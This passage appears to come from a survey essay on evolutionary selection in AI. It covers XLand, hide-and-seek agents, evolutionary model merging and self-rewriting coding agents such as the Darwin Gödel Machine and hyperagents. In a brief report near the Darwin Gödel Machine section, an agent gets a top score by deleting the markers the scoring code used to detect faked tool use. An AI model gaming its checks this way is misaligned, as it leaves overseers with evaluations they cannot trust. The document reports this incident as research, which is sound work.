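Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, came much closer to deliberately selecting for general ability. Their agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with automatically generated landscapes and games. Each game combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one" or "see the opponent", and players may compete, cooperate or do both.

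Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before using a task, the system ran it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task if the agent rarely scored high but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Population-based training adjusted the thresholds for these criteria, so tasks could get harder as the agents improved. This is one way to deal with the problem that a fixed set of tests soon stops separating good agents from better ones.

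The fitness function rewarded broad competence. For most of the training, it compared agents on the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of their scores across tasks. One agent replaced another only if it was at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

Suppose one agent scores 100 on 60 percent of tasks and 0 on the rest, while another scores 40 on every task. The first has percentile scores of 0, 0 and 100, and the second's are all 40, so neither replaces the other. If the first scored 100 on only 30 percent of tasks, its percentile scores would all be 0, and the second would replace it. In the nightly laboratory, a rule like this would have protected a fairly broad coder, but not a pure coder or a pure negotiator.

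The researchers trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first learned by distillation from the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the new generation's pool of opponents. In the first two generations, agents earned rewards for achieving a goal, undoing it and achieving it again, which encouraged them to explore. From the third generation on, they earned the game's normal reward.

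| Result on held-out tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The scores are relative to the best mixture of agents trained for each kind of goal, so they can exceed 100 percent. Stooke and colleagues say that the third generation quickly overtook the second because it finally trained on the true reward. As with the citrate-eating bacteria, the fast gain followed a change in what the system rewarded, so it is weak evidence of a hidden threshold in general ability.

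The held-out test had 11,746 combinations of worlds, games and other players. The final agent earned some reward on every task that humans could do. It also managed versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, although it had trained on neither. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task often improved its score greatly, whereas agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that each part helped, including the population-based training. Adapting the tasks to the agents was particularly important.

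XLand is this section's best example of separate abilities coming together in one agent, which could navigate, move objects, and compete or cooperate as needed. But all the tasks shared the same controls, the same physics and a small set of objects in three colours and four shapes. The agent was general within XLand, which people had designed so that its tasks varied gradually. Going from writing code to negotiating prices is a much bigger step than going from one XLand task to the next.

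DeepMind's follow-up system, AdA, could get better at an unfamiliar task through practice. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared it with human players on 30 held-out tasks. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the humans, especially in the first few attempts. Learning through practice is a broader ability than scoring well on the first try, though the test tasks came from the same family as AdA's training tasks.

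### Sudden changes in hide-and-seek

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the agents' behaviour changed much more abruptly. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and their only goal was to win. The paper identifies six distinct phases of strategy. For example, hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

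Each new strategy changed what was worth learning next. A ramp is hardly useful to a seeker while the hiders are in the open, but very useful once they are behind walls. The seekers may have needed only a small improvement in handling objects to start using ramps. If this raised their win rate against good shelters from 10 percent to 80 percent, a chart of their results would show a large jump, then a drop as soon as the hiders learned to counter ramps.

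It is therefore unlikely that any single phase was a jump in general ability. The agents had found a better way to play the same game, and a win rate against an opponent that also changes is a poor measure of overall progress. Baker and colleagues proposed a better measure, based on transferring the agents to separate tests of particular skills and comparing them with agents trained in other ways. If agents suddenly improved on many of those tests in a new phase, that would be evidence of a jump in general ability. The experiment does show that steady training can produce sudden changes in behaviour when agents compete, so safety researchers can't count on seeing a weaker version of every strategy first.

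### Clune's case for automating the whole process

People designed the learning algorithms and the worlds in all of these projects. Clune (2019) argued in *AI-GAs* for automating those parts too. An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would search for the structure of the network, the way it learns, and the environments it learns in. Clune considered the search for environments the hardest and least studied of the three. XLand, which appeared two years later, can be seen as a step toward it.

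Clune starts from the history of computer vision. Researchers first wrote the rules for recognising objects by hand. Later they wrote only the feature detectors and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they let it learn almost everything. The learned systems worked better and applied to more tasks. Clune expects that learning algorithms will also come to be learned instead of designed by hand.

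Clune also doubts that people can assemble general intelligence from parts. Researchers have invented dozens of components, such as kinds of memory and ways of exploring, and a component that works well with some may fail with others. Somebody would have to find the right versions and make them all work together. An automated search could judge combinations by their results without anyone understanding how the parts interact. Clune also points out that evolution produced human minds this way, so the approach can work in principle.

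The main objection is that such selection would take too much computation, and Clune agrees that evolution used an enormous amount. Each AlphaStar agent used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days. Testing 10,000 learning algorithms at that scale would take a single chip more than 38,000 years, and evolution tried vastly more than 10,000 designs. Clune thinks researchers could find shortcuts that keep what made evolution successful, but he considers how to do so an open question.

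The DeepMind projects found shortcuts that greatly reduce the compute selection needs. Population-based training tests new settings on networks that are already partly trained, so it doesn't have to restart training for each test, but it favours changes that improve performance quickly. When a change is too big to make during training, distillation lets a network with the new design learn from an old one instead of starting from scratch. Both methods also make selection depend on what the current agents already do well.

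Clune thought an AI-GA would probably reach general AI before the manual approach. So far the most general systems have been language models, which people designed and then trained by gradient descent on human writing. That supports his view that learning works better than hand-coding, but it is evidence against his prediction that a search over learning algorithms and environments would reach general AI first.

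### Selection on language models

Population-based training of a large language model would be expensive, because a population of forty would mean forty training runs at once. Evolution strategies are more practical, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports the first success in using them to adjust all the weights of such large models. According to the paper, other researchers had mostly ignored the method because they believed it couldn't work on networks that large. The paper proposes it as an alternative to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning.

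The result makes score-based training of large models much more plausible. But evolution strategies don't copy winners, so lineages don't compete over many generations and agents don't face rivals that have learned their weaknesses.

Gan and Isola's experiment comes closer, but it had only one round of selection. XLand needed far more, including repeated copying, increasingly hard tasks, and five generations of teaching. Other researchers have tried to avoid that much computation by combining the weights of existing models, or by evolving the code around a model without changing the model itself.

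Scoring could be as big an obstacle as computing power. A match of Capture the Flag or StarCraft has a clear winner, and the agents can play millions of matches without a person watching. Computer code and some mathematics are also easy to score reliably. Negotiation, advice and long research projects mostly aren't, so strong selection on language models would probably act most strongly on the few abilities that are easy to check.

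## Language models merged by evolutionary search

In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, combined a Japanese language model with two mathematics models, and the result solved more Japanese mathematics problems than any of the three. The company mixed the models' existing weights without further training, using an evolutionary search to set the proportions. This is the closest a real experiment has come to crossing the laboratory's best coder with its best negotiator. It also tests the building-block hypothesis on systems far larger than strings of 64 digits.

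### Adding up what models have learned

Merging usually starts from models with a common ancestor. A developer publishes a general language model, and other people fine-tune copies of it for their own tasks. The copies keep the ancestor's arrangement of weights, and fine-tuning shifts most of the weights only slightly. Subtracting the ancestor's weights from a copy's weights gives a list of changes called a task vector. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that adding several task vectors to the ancestor can produce one model that does well on all the tasks.

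For two fine-tuned models, the formula is

w = w₀ + a·t₁ + b·t₂

where w₀ is the ancestor's weights, t₁ and t₂ are the task vectors, and a and b set how much of each to add. If a and b are both ½, the result is the plain average of the two models.

Suppose the models have only three weights. The table shows how far each weight moves from the ancestor's value.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
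|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Japanese model | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Half of each | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| All of each | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Weight 1 changed by the same amount in both models, so adding half of each vector gives exactly that change. Weight 2 changed only in the mathematics model, so averaging halves the change. The changes to weight 3 mostly cancel out. Adding both vectors in full restores the change to weight 2 but doubles the change to weight 1, and no choice of a and b can match both models' changes to weight 3. Researchers call this problem interference.

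A method called TIES reduces interference by discarding each model's smallest changes, finding whether the remaining changes to each weight are positive or negative overall, and averaging only those with that sign. In this example, if no change is small enough to discard, TIES gives +0.4, +0.6 and +0.5. This keeps the mathematics model's changes in full but loses the Japanese model's change to weight 3. Another method, DARE, sets randomly chosen changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both methods can work in large models because many of the changes are redundant.

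### Searching for a recipe

These methods have several settings that people used to choose by trial and error. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) chose them with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. Each recipe had two numbers per parent, one for how strongly to add its task vector and one for how many of its changes to keep. CMA-ES samples a batch of recipes, builds and scores the merged models, and then samples the next batch closer to the recipes that did best.

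Merging three parents required choosing only six numbers. The researchers' settings imply nine recipes per generation, so their 1,000 trials came to about 111 generations. Each trial scored a merged model on 1,069 problems, for about a million answers in total. Scoring takes the most computation in this kind of search, according to *Model Merging* (2026), because merging is only arithmetic.

Akiba and colleagues also searched for new ways to stack the parents' layers, the successive stages in which a language model processes text. They took two parents with 32 layers each, repeated all 64 layers three times in a row, and let the search switch each of the 192 positions on or off. That allows about 6 × 10⁵⁷ stacks, of which the search tried 12,800. A layer can fail when its input comes from a layer it wasn't trained to follow, so the search also evolved a scaling factor for each new connection.

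In both searches, selection acted on recipes for combining a fixed set of parent models. A good merged model didn't become a parent of the next one, so the process resembled breeding much less than the nightly laboratory did. Selection may not have needed a population. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to pick the next recipe, does about as well with far fewer trials, particularly when it only has to choose mixing weights.

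### The Japanese mathematics model

The three parent models were all derived from Mistral 7B, which has seven billion weights. The final test was 250 school mathematics problems in Japanese that the search had not used. An answer counted only if the number was right and the working was in Japanese. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of general Japanese ability.

| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
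|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| Mathematics parent, WizardMath | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Mathematics parent, Abel | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Child with mixed weights | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Child with restacked layers | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Child with both | 55.2% | 66.2 |
| Best standard merge without search | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the search problems | 43.2% | 55.9 |

These problems need both abilities, and the child with mixed weights beat its best parent by 22 points. Most of that gain came from the search, since the best standard recipe gained only 5 points. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 problems also helped less, and the best of those models lost some of its general Japanese. Mixing weights also worked reasonably well in other conditions. Adding eight irrelevant models, such as a German one and a biomedical one, lowered the score from 50.0 to 40.8 percent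 in a slightly modified search. With two larger parents that scored 13.2 and 8.0 percent, the child with mixed weights scored 31.2 percent.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes Japanese mathematical reasoning as "a capability present in neither parent model individually". That seems too strong, because one parent already solved 30 percent of the problems. WizardMath solves 83.2 percent of the English problems from which the Japanese test was translated, so it could do most of the mathematics but had trouble reading the questions or answering in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues looked at problems that a restacked model had solved and its mathematics parent had failed, and found that the parent had sometimes reasoned correctly in English. As with the citrate-eating bacteria, a large gain on the test came from an ability that was already nearly present.

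There is some evidence that the improvement extended beyond Japanese mathematics, the only subject the search tested. The child with mixed weights scored 4.4 points higher than the Japanese parent on the nine general tests. About half of that gain came from a mathematics test, and most of the rest came from reading comprehension and question answering. The child was worse than the Japanese parent at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

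The merged model's score was a jump compared with other open Japanese models, two of which were ten times its size and scored 17.2 and 13.6 percent on the mathematics test. But commercial systems had already reached that level, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scoring 50.4 percent and GPT-4 scoring 78.8.

### Letting the children breed

Sakana AI's later methods more closely resemble laboratory selection experiments, because merged models return to the population as parents. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) began with three specialist models derived from Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3. One wrote Python code, one queried databases and one operated a computer through typed commands.

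CycleQD keeps a separate grid of models for each skill. In the coding grid, a model's position depends on how well it handles databases and operating systems, and only the model that codes best in each cell is kept. A model that is strong at coding but poor with databases therefore can't replace one that is average at coding but good with databases. In each generation, the method picks two parents from one grid, mixes their task vectors, alters the child slightly, and considers it for all three grids. After 1,200 generations, it merges the best model from each grid into one.

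| Model | Coding | Databases | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database specialist | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Operating-system specialist | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Plain average of the three | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| One model trained on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

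The final model beat every specialist on coding and operating-system tasks but scored below the database specialist on database tasks. Averaging the specialists without any search gave the same operating-system score, so selection mostly helped with databases and coding. The average score rose gradually and levelled off at around the thousandth generation.

Each test covered one skill, so the results don't show whether the merged model could handle a task that needed all three. It did better than the original Llama model on two unfamiliar coding tests, but its mathematics score was 12 percent lower. Selection had combined three skills in one model but had not made it better at other things on average. Across six kinds of test outside the selected tasks, it averaged 99 percent of the original model's performance.

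*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) dealt more directly with the problem that ruined the Royal Road runs, where one successful string's descendants filled the population. In its method, the models that solve a training problem share a fixed amount of credit for it. If ten models solve the problem, each gets a tenth of the credit that a single solver would get. In the nightly laboratory, the only negotiator would earn as much from one negotiation as a coder earns from ten problems that nine other coders also solve.

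After choosing one parent, the method favours a second that does well on problems where the first does badly, a preference called attraction. It then cuts both networks at a random point and mixes them in different proportions on either side of the cut.

The researchers merged a mathematics model with an agent trained to shop on a simulated website.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
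|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Child, ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Child, competition and attraction | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The child model scored much better overall than either parent, but it lost almost half of the mathematics skill. No part of the test required both mathematics and shopping. Competition seems to have mattered more than attraction, since removing attraction lowered the average by less than half a point. The ordinary genetic algorithm collapsed onto one solution, much as the Royal Road populations did.

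### Merging compared with joint training

A laboratory that wants one model with two skills could train it on both. If that works as well for the same money, merging is a convenience, and we learn little from it about what selection can add. Akiba and colleagues couldn't compare merging with joint training because much of the parent models' training data was private. Abrantes and colleagues didn't make the comparison for their language models.

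Kuroki and colleagues compared CycleQD with a single model trained jointly on a mixture of data, and CycleQD scored 5.4 points higher. But CycleQD used about 410 hours of processor time, in addition to the time spent training the three specialists, whereas the joint model used about 200. The researchers also did not tune the joint model's data mixture, which may have lowered its score. A plain average of the specialists, which needed no search, came within 0.3 points of the joint model.

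*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) provides a more evenly matched comparison. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train one model on easy digital-assistant tasks, another on medium ones and a third on both sets, then merged the first two. The merged versions of the two specialists had each trained for five rounds, ten in total, and the joint model reached its best version after nine. If each round took about the same amount of compute, the two approaches used similar amounts up to that point.

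On 168 new tasks, all the trained models succeeded between 12 and 16 percent of the time, compared with 6.6 percent for the original model. The differences between the specialists, the merges and the joint model were too small to distinguish from chance, but with so few successes, the test could have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The specialists differed only in the difficulty of their tasks, so merging them was easier than merging a coding model with a negotiation model. The merges did not use evolutionary search.

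The most informative experiment on selection is in Gilestro (2026), *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. Gilestro started three lines of descent from one 1.5-billion-weight model. Each line learned the same six skills, one per generation, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. The lines learned them in different orders, so early on each had skills that the others lacked.

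| Policy | Share correct after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge with another line every generation | 0.27 |
| Train one model on the same six skills | 0.80 |

Lines that could merge scored higher early on, at 0.68 against 0.60 for lines that never merged, but the lead had disappeared by the fifth generation. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the worst line with a copy of the best after every generation. This also raised scores early but left the final level almost unchanged, at 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with it.

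Merging and selection both sped up progress for a while, but neither took the models beyond what ordinary training achieved. The experiment was small, and its design guaranteed that every line would eventually learn every skill, which left merging little to add by the end. A laboratory where no single line ever learns all the skills might benefit from merging for longer, but merging would still have to do better than training one agent on everything.

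### Abilities that no parent had

A merge can improve on its parents. Gilestro merged specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and the child scored 0.65 across all three, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. It was also the only kind of model competent at all three. On harder versions of the tasks, with a larger model, the child scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. That result favours Drexler's picture of specialised systems working side by side.

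It is harder to show that merging creates an ability from nothing. With fixed task vectors, changing a and b only moves the child around a plane in a space with billions of dimensions. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to escape this restriction in *Model Merging to Evolution*. They merged ten specialists and then ran evolution strategies from the result, with ten noisy variants in each of ten rounds.

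Wang and colleagues prove that the added noise can carry the model's weights outside the combinations of its parents' weights, but new weights don't necessarily give the model a new ability. Success on problems that every parent had failed would be better evidence. Akiba and colleagues report some successes of this kind, but those problems required both Japanese and mathematics, and the parents already had each skill separately. A model that gives slightly different answers from its parents will also get lucky on some problems they failed, especially on multiple-choice tests.

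A merged model can outperform both parents even when its weights lie between theirs, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Restricting the search to weights between the parents' therefore doesn't rule out new abilities. So far, though, the clear gains are in skills that at least one parent already had, or in tasks that combine such skills.

### When parents don't fit together

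Shared ancestry matters because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them can mix unrelated parts. Gilestro could repair this in small image classifiers by reordering and rescaling the units before merging, but reordering didn't help when the parents had learned contradictory answers.

Gilestro found the same problem in language models. When the instruction didn't specify which way to sort a list, one specialist had learned to sort in one direction and another in the opposite direction. Each scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on such questions under its own convention, while the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted moderately well how much performance a merge would lose, while the distance between their weights barely predicted it.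 A laboratory could therefore give a coding model and a negotiating model the same few hundred questions and compare their answers before deciding whether to merge them.

It is unclear whether longer specialisation makes merging harder. Gilestro trained specialists on unrelated tasks for up to twelve passes through their data, and the merges improved. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* that plain averaging got much worse once specialists had trained for too long, while methods that discard some of the changes worked best when specialists had trained well past the usual stopping point. The effect probably depends on the merging method and on how much the tasks overlap.

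Merging is fast mainly because the parent models have already been trained. Abrantes and colleagues needed about a day on four processors for each search, whereas Akiba and colleagues estimate that the Japanese training behind one of their parents could have taken more than 10,000 processor hours. Abrantes and colleagues also left out random mutation because it works badly on large models, so everything in their merged model came from its two parents. If none of the laboratory's agents has learned to plan, merging the coder with the negotiator is unlikely to produce an agent that can plan.

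## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Computer code is easier for selection to work on than the weights of a large model. Random edits break most programs, but a language model can read a program, guess what is holding it back, and write a change that has a fair chance of helping. Several research groups now let language models supply the mutations, in a loop like this:

1. Pick a program from an archive of earlier versions.
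2. Ask a language model to change it.
3. Run the changed program and score it with automatic tests.
4. If it passes, add it to the archive, where it can become a parent.
5. Go back to step 1.

In some systems the program is a solution to a problem, such as a method for multiplying matrices. In others it is an agent that writes the changes to its own code. Unlike a better solution to one problem, a better agent might make the next search faster, because it may also be better at improving itself.

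### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, evolves solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a language model that mutates the better programs in a population and an evaluator that acts as the fitness function. People write the evaluator and a simple starting program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, high-scoring programs return to the database, and the system keeps some variety by evolving separate groups or saving the best program of each kind, much as CycleQD did with merged models.

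AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly into blocks, so the saving builds up, and the work of multiplying two N×N matrices grows roughly as N^2.792 instead of N^2.807. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38 cases and beat it in 14.

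A later paper, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), used AlphaEvolve to rewrite a program that searches for a limit on this exponent. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor. The search did better when each new program inherited its parent's best answer as well as its code. The researchers then checked the final limit in exact arithmetic, which rules out a good score caused by rounding.

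AlphaEvolve is a fairly general tool, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among its other uses. But each search produces one narrow program, and a program that multiplies matrices can't schedule a data centre. The search also doesn't train the language model, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. People also do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

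### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic programs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests.

The experiment started with a single coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short Python program that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from the archive. That agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature, and wrote the feature into its own code. The system then tested the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent could still edit code, the system tested it on 50 more, and it tested the strongest agents on a further 140.

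The selection was very mild. Every agent that could still edit code stayed in the archive and could become a parent. An agent's chance of being picked rose with its score and fell with the number of working children it already had. The nightly laboratory does almost the opposite, deleting 99 percent of its agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent using the model o3-mini to solve the tasks. Most of the changes sound like things a human engineer would try. For example, agents learned to view a file a few lines at a time instead of all at once, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

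Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to later agents couldn't help with further improvement. It made early gains that soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. Because this version also removed selection by score, the comparison doesn't show whether keeping an archive is better than always modifying the best agent so far.

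The improvements carried over to other programming tests, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Evolving an agent on Polyglot raised its SWE-bench Verified score only from 20 to 24.5 percent. These results are reasonable evidence of general programming skill, but not of skill outside programming.

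In a side experiment, the researchers had the system try to fix a fault in which agents claim to have used tools they never used. One agent got a top score without fixing the fault by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect it.

SWE-bench Verified has since been discredited as a measure of coding ability. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training. The 50 percent score is therefore hard to interpret as a level of skill. The 30-point gain is easier to trust, because the same language model powered the agent before and after, so anything it had memorised was available both times. A better program might still have helped the model use more of what it had memorised.

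The run tested 80 agents in about two weeks. Its best agent roughly equalled the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but fell short of the best commercial ones. So the system quickly caught up with work that people had already done, but didn't break the trend. The number of agents was also small, and testing one generation of 5,000 at the same rate on the same equipment would take more than two years.

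### Choosing which agents to copy

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. This helps identify stepping stones, because a mediocre agent with excellent descendants counts as a good parent.

*Organon* (2026) shows what happens when selection concentrates on the best candidate. Its agent was searching for a good program for a contest problem and noticed that its selection rule put about 90 percent of the weight on one candidate, the best so far. It changed the rule to demote candidates whose recent offspring had all failed. Later, eight nearly identical candidates took up six of eight attempts, while one attempt on a different candidate produced the largest gain of the run. The agent then reserved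 part of the search for neglected ideas.

This is the same crowding that spoiled the Royal Road runs, but here the agent noticed it in its own records. The score rose from 3.67 million to 8.88 million in nine steps, and no step accounted for more than about a quarter of the total gain. Of the 100 candidates, 38 beat their parents, a far higher share than random mutation usually produces.

### Hyperagents

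The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. It also depended on rewriting an agent being a coding task, because an agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would be no better at modifying its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The first does the task, and the second writes changes to the whole program, including itself. The researchers kept the archive, and in the main experiments they kept the rule for choosing parents fixed.

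On the coding benchmark Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by about the same amount, so being able to edit the improver brought no visible advantage there. It made more difference in two other areas, which the researchers combined in a single run. In paper review, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the robot task, it wrote a reward function, which another program used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

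| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, improver kept fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The evolved scores are medians of five runs on tasks not used for selection. The full system clearly beat both reduced versions. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance.

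The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review exaggerates how much the agent's judgment improved. The original agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On a yes-or-no question, getting the format right is enough to raise the score a lot. In one run, an agent that accepted 94 percent of the papers was still right 52 percent of the time. So the improvement in judgment is probably closer to 20 points than 70.

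The robot result is better evidence of some generality. During selection, agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. Most of the evolved agents wrote rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted system's rewards often only made it stand tall.

The hyperagents also built tools to track their progress. One kept notes on earlier generations, recording that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine their strengths. Neither maize nor merged networks can recombine in this way, because the agent can read both parents and decide what to take from each. This doesn't always work, though. Two generations later, the reviewer was so lenient that it accepted nearly everything.

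### Did the gains speed up?

If an agent gets better at improving itself, each round of progress should come faster than the last. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this idea by moving hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part of the hyperagents that writes changes and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good grader.

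The original improver produced graders with a median score of 0, while the evolved improvers reached 0.63. When the researchers transferred only the improver, without the part that does the task, the result was 0.62. So the hyperagents had learned something about how to improve an agent that also worked in an area that was new to them.

The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. When the improver could keep changing for 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Like Gilestro's merging lines with their six skills, the transferred agents improved sooner but hardly ended up better. The starting score of 0 was another format failure. When the researchers began with a grader that already worked, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

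In early trials the system could also rewrite its own rule for choosing parents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the rules it found beat random choice but were worse than the hand-designed ones. The researchers write that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that systems can keep useful changes, and in limited settings can improve how they make later ones, but that reliable acceleration remains unproven.

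### When the best score is only luck

All these systems depend on telling better agents from worse ones, which is hard because an agent's score on the same set of tasks varies from run to run. A coding agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. Its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065

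or 6.5 percentage points. The difference between two such agents varies by √2 times as much, about 9.1 points. If a change to the code truly adds 3 points, the improved agent is only a third of a standard deviation ahead, and it wins a single comparison about 63 percent of the time (counting a tie as half a win). More tasks help, but slowly.

| Tasks attempted by each agent | Chance that the better agent wins |
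|---|---|
| 60 | 63% |
| 240 | 74% |
| 600 | 85% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

These figures are for the worst case, where the agents have a 50% chance of solving each task. There would be no noise if the agents always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half, and real sets of tasks fall between these two cases.

Picking the top scorer from a large group makes the problem worse. If 80 agents all had a true pass rate of 50 percent, the best of them would score about 66 percent on 60 tasks by luck alone. Breeders would say that noise like this lowers heritability.

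The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench Verified was too large to be mostly luck. Testing 80 copies of its original agent, with a true pass rate of 20 percent, would have produced a top score of around 33 percent by chance, far below the 50 percent it reached. But its Polyglot run shows fairly well how picking the top scorer can exaggerate a gain. On the 50 tasks used for selection, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent. On the full benchmark, the original agent again scored about 14 percent but the winner scored only 30.7 percent, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

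### Selection no better than a coin flip

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran seven methods that improve an agent by changing its instructions, its stored notes or the program around it, while the language model stays fixed. From 1,030 separate runs, they concluded that these methods propose plenty of good changes but can't identify which ones are good.

To test this, the researchers collected 100 sets of written advice for an agent that works through a computer's command line. They ran the agent many times with each set to find out how good the advice really was, then checked whether the usual selection methods would have picked the better sets.

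| How the better of two is chosen | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 50.0% |
| Higher score on one attempt per task | 49.7% |
| Rules from two existing methods, two attempts per task | 48.6% |
| A language model compares the two attempts | 49.0% |

None of these did better than chance. About 30 of the 100 candidates made the agent perform worse than it did with no advice, and the usual rule of accepting any candidate that scores higher didn't filter them out.

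Good candidates did exist. In a similar pool, the agent solved 49.2 percent of new tasks on average, but 57.5 percent with the best piece of advice. Some of the top scorer's lead was again luck. When the researchers allowed for luck, choosing the best of 100 candidates for each task still added 3 or 4 points more than it would have if all the candidates were equally good.

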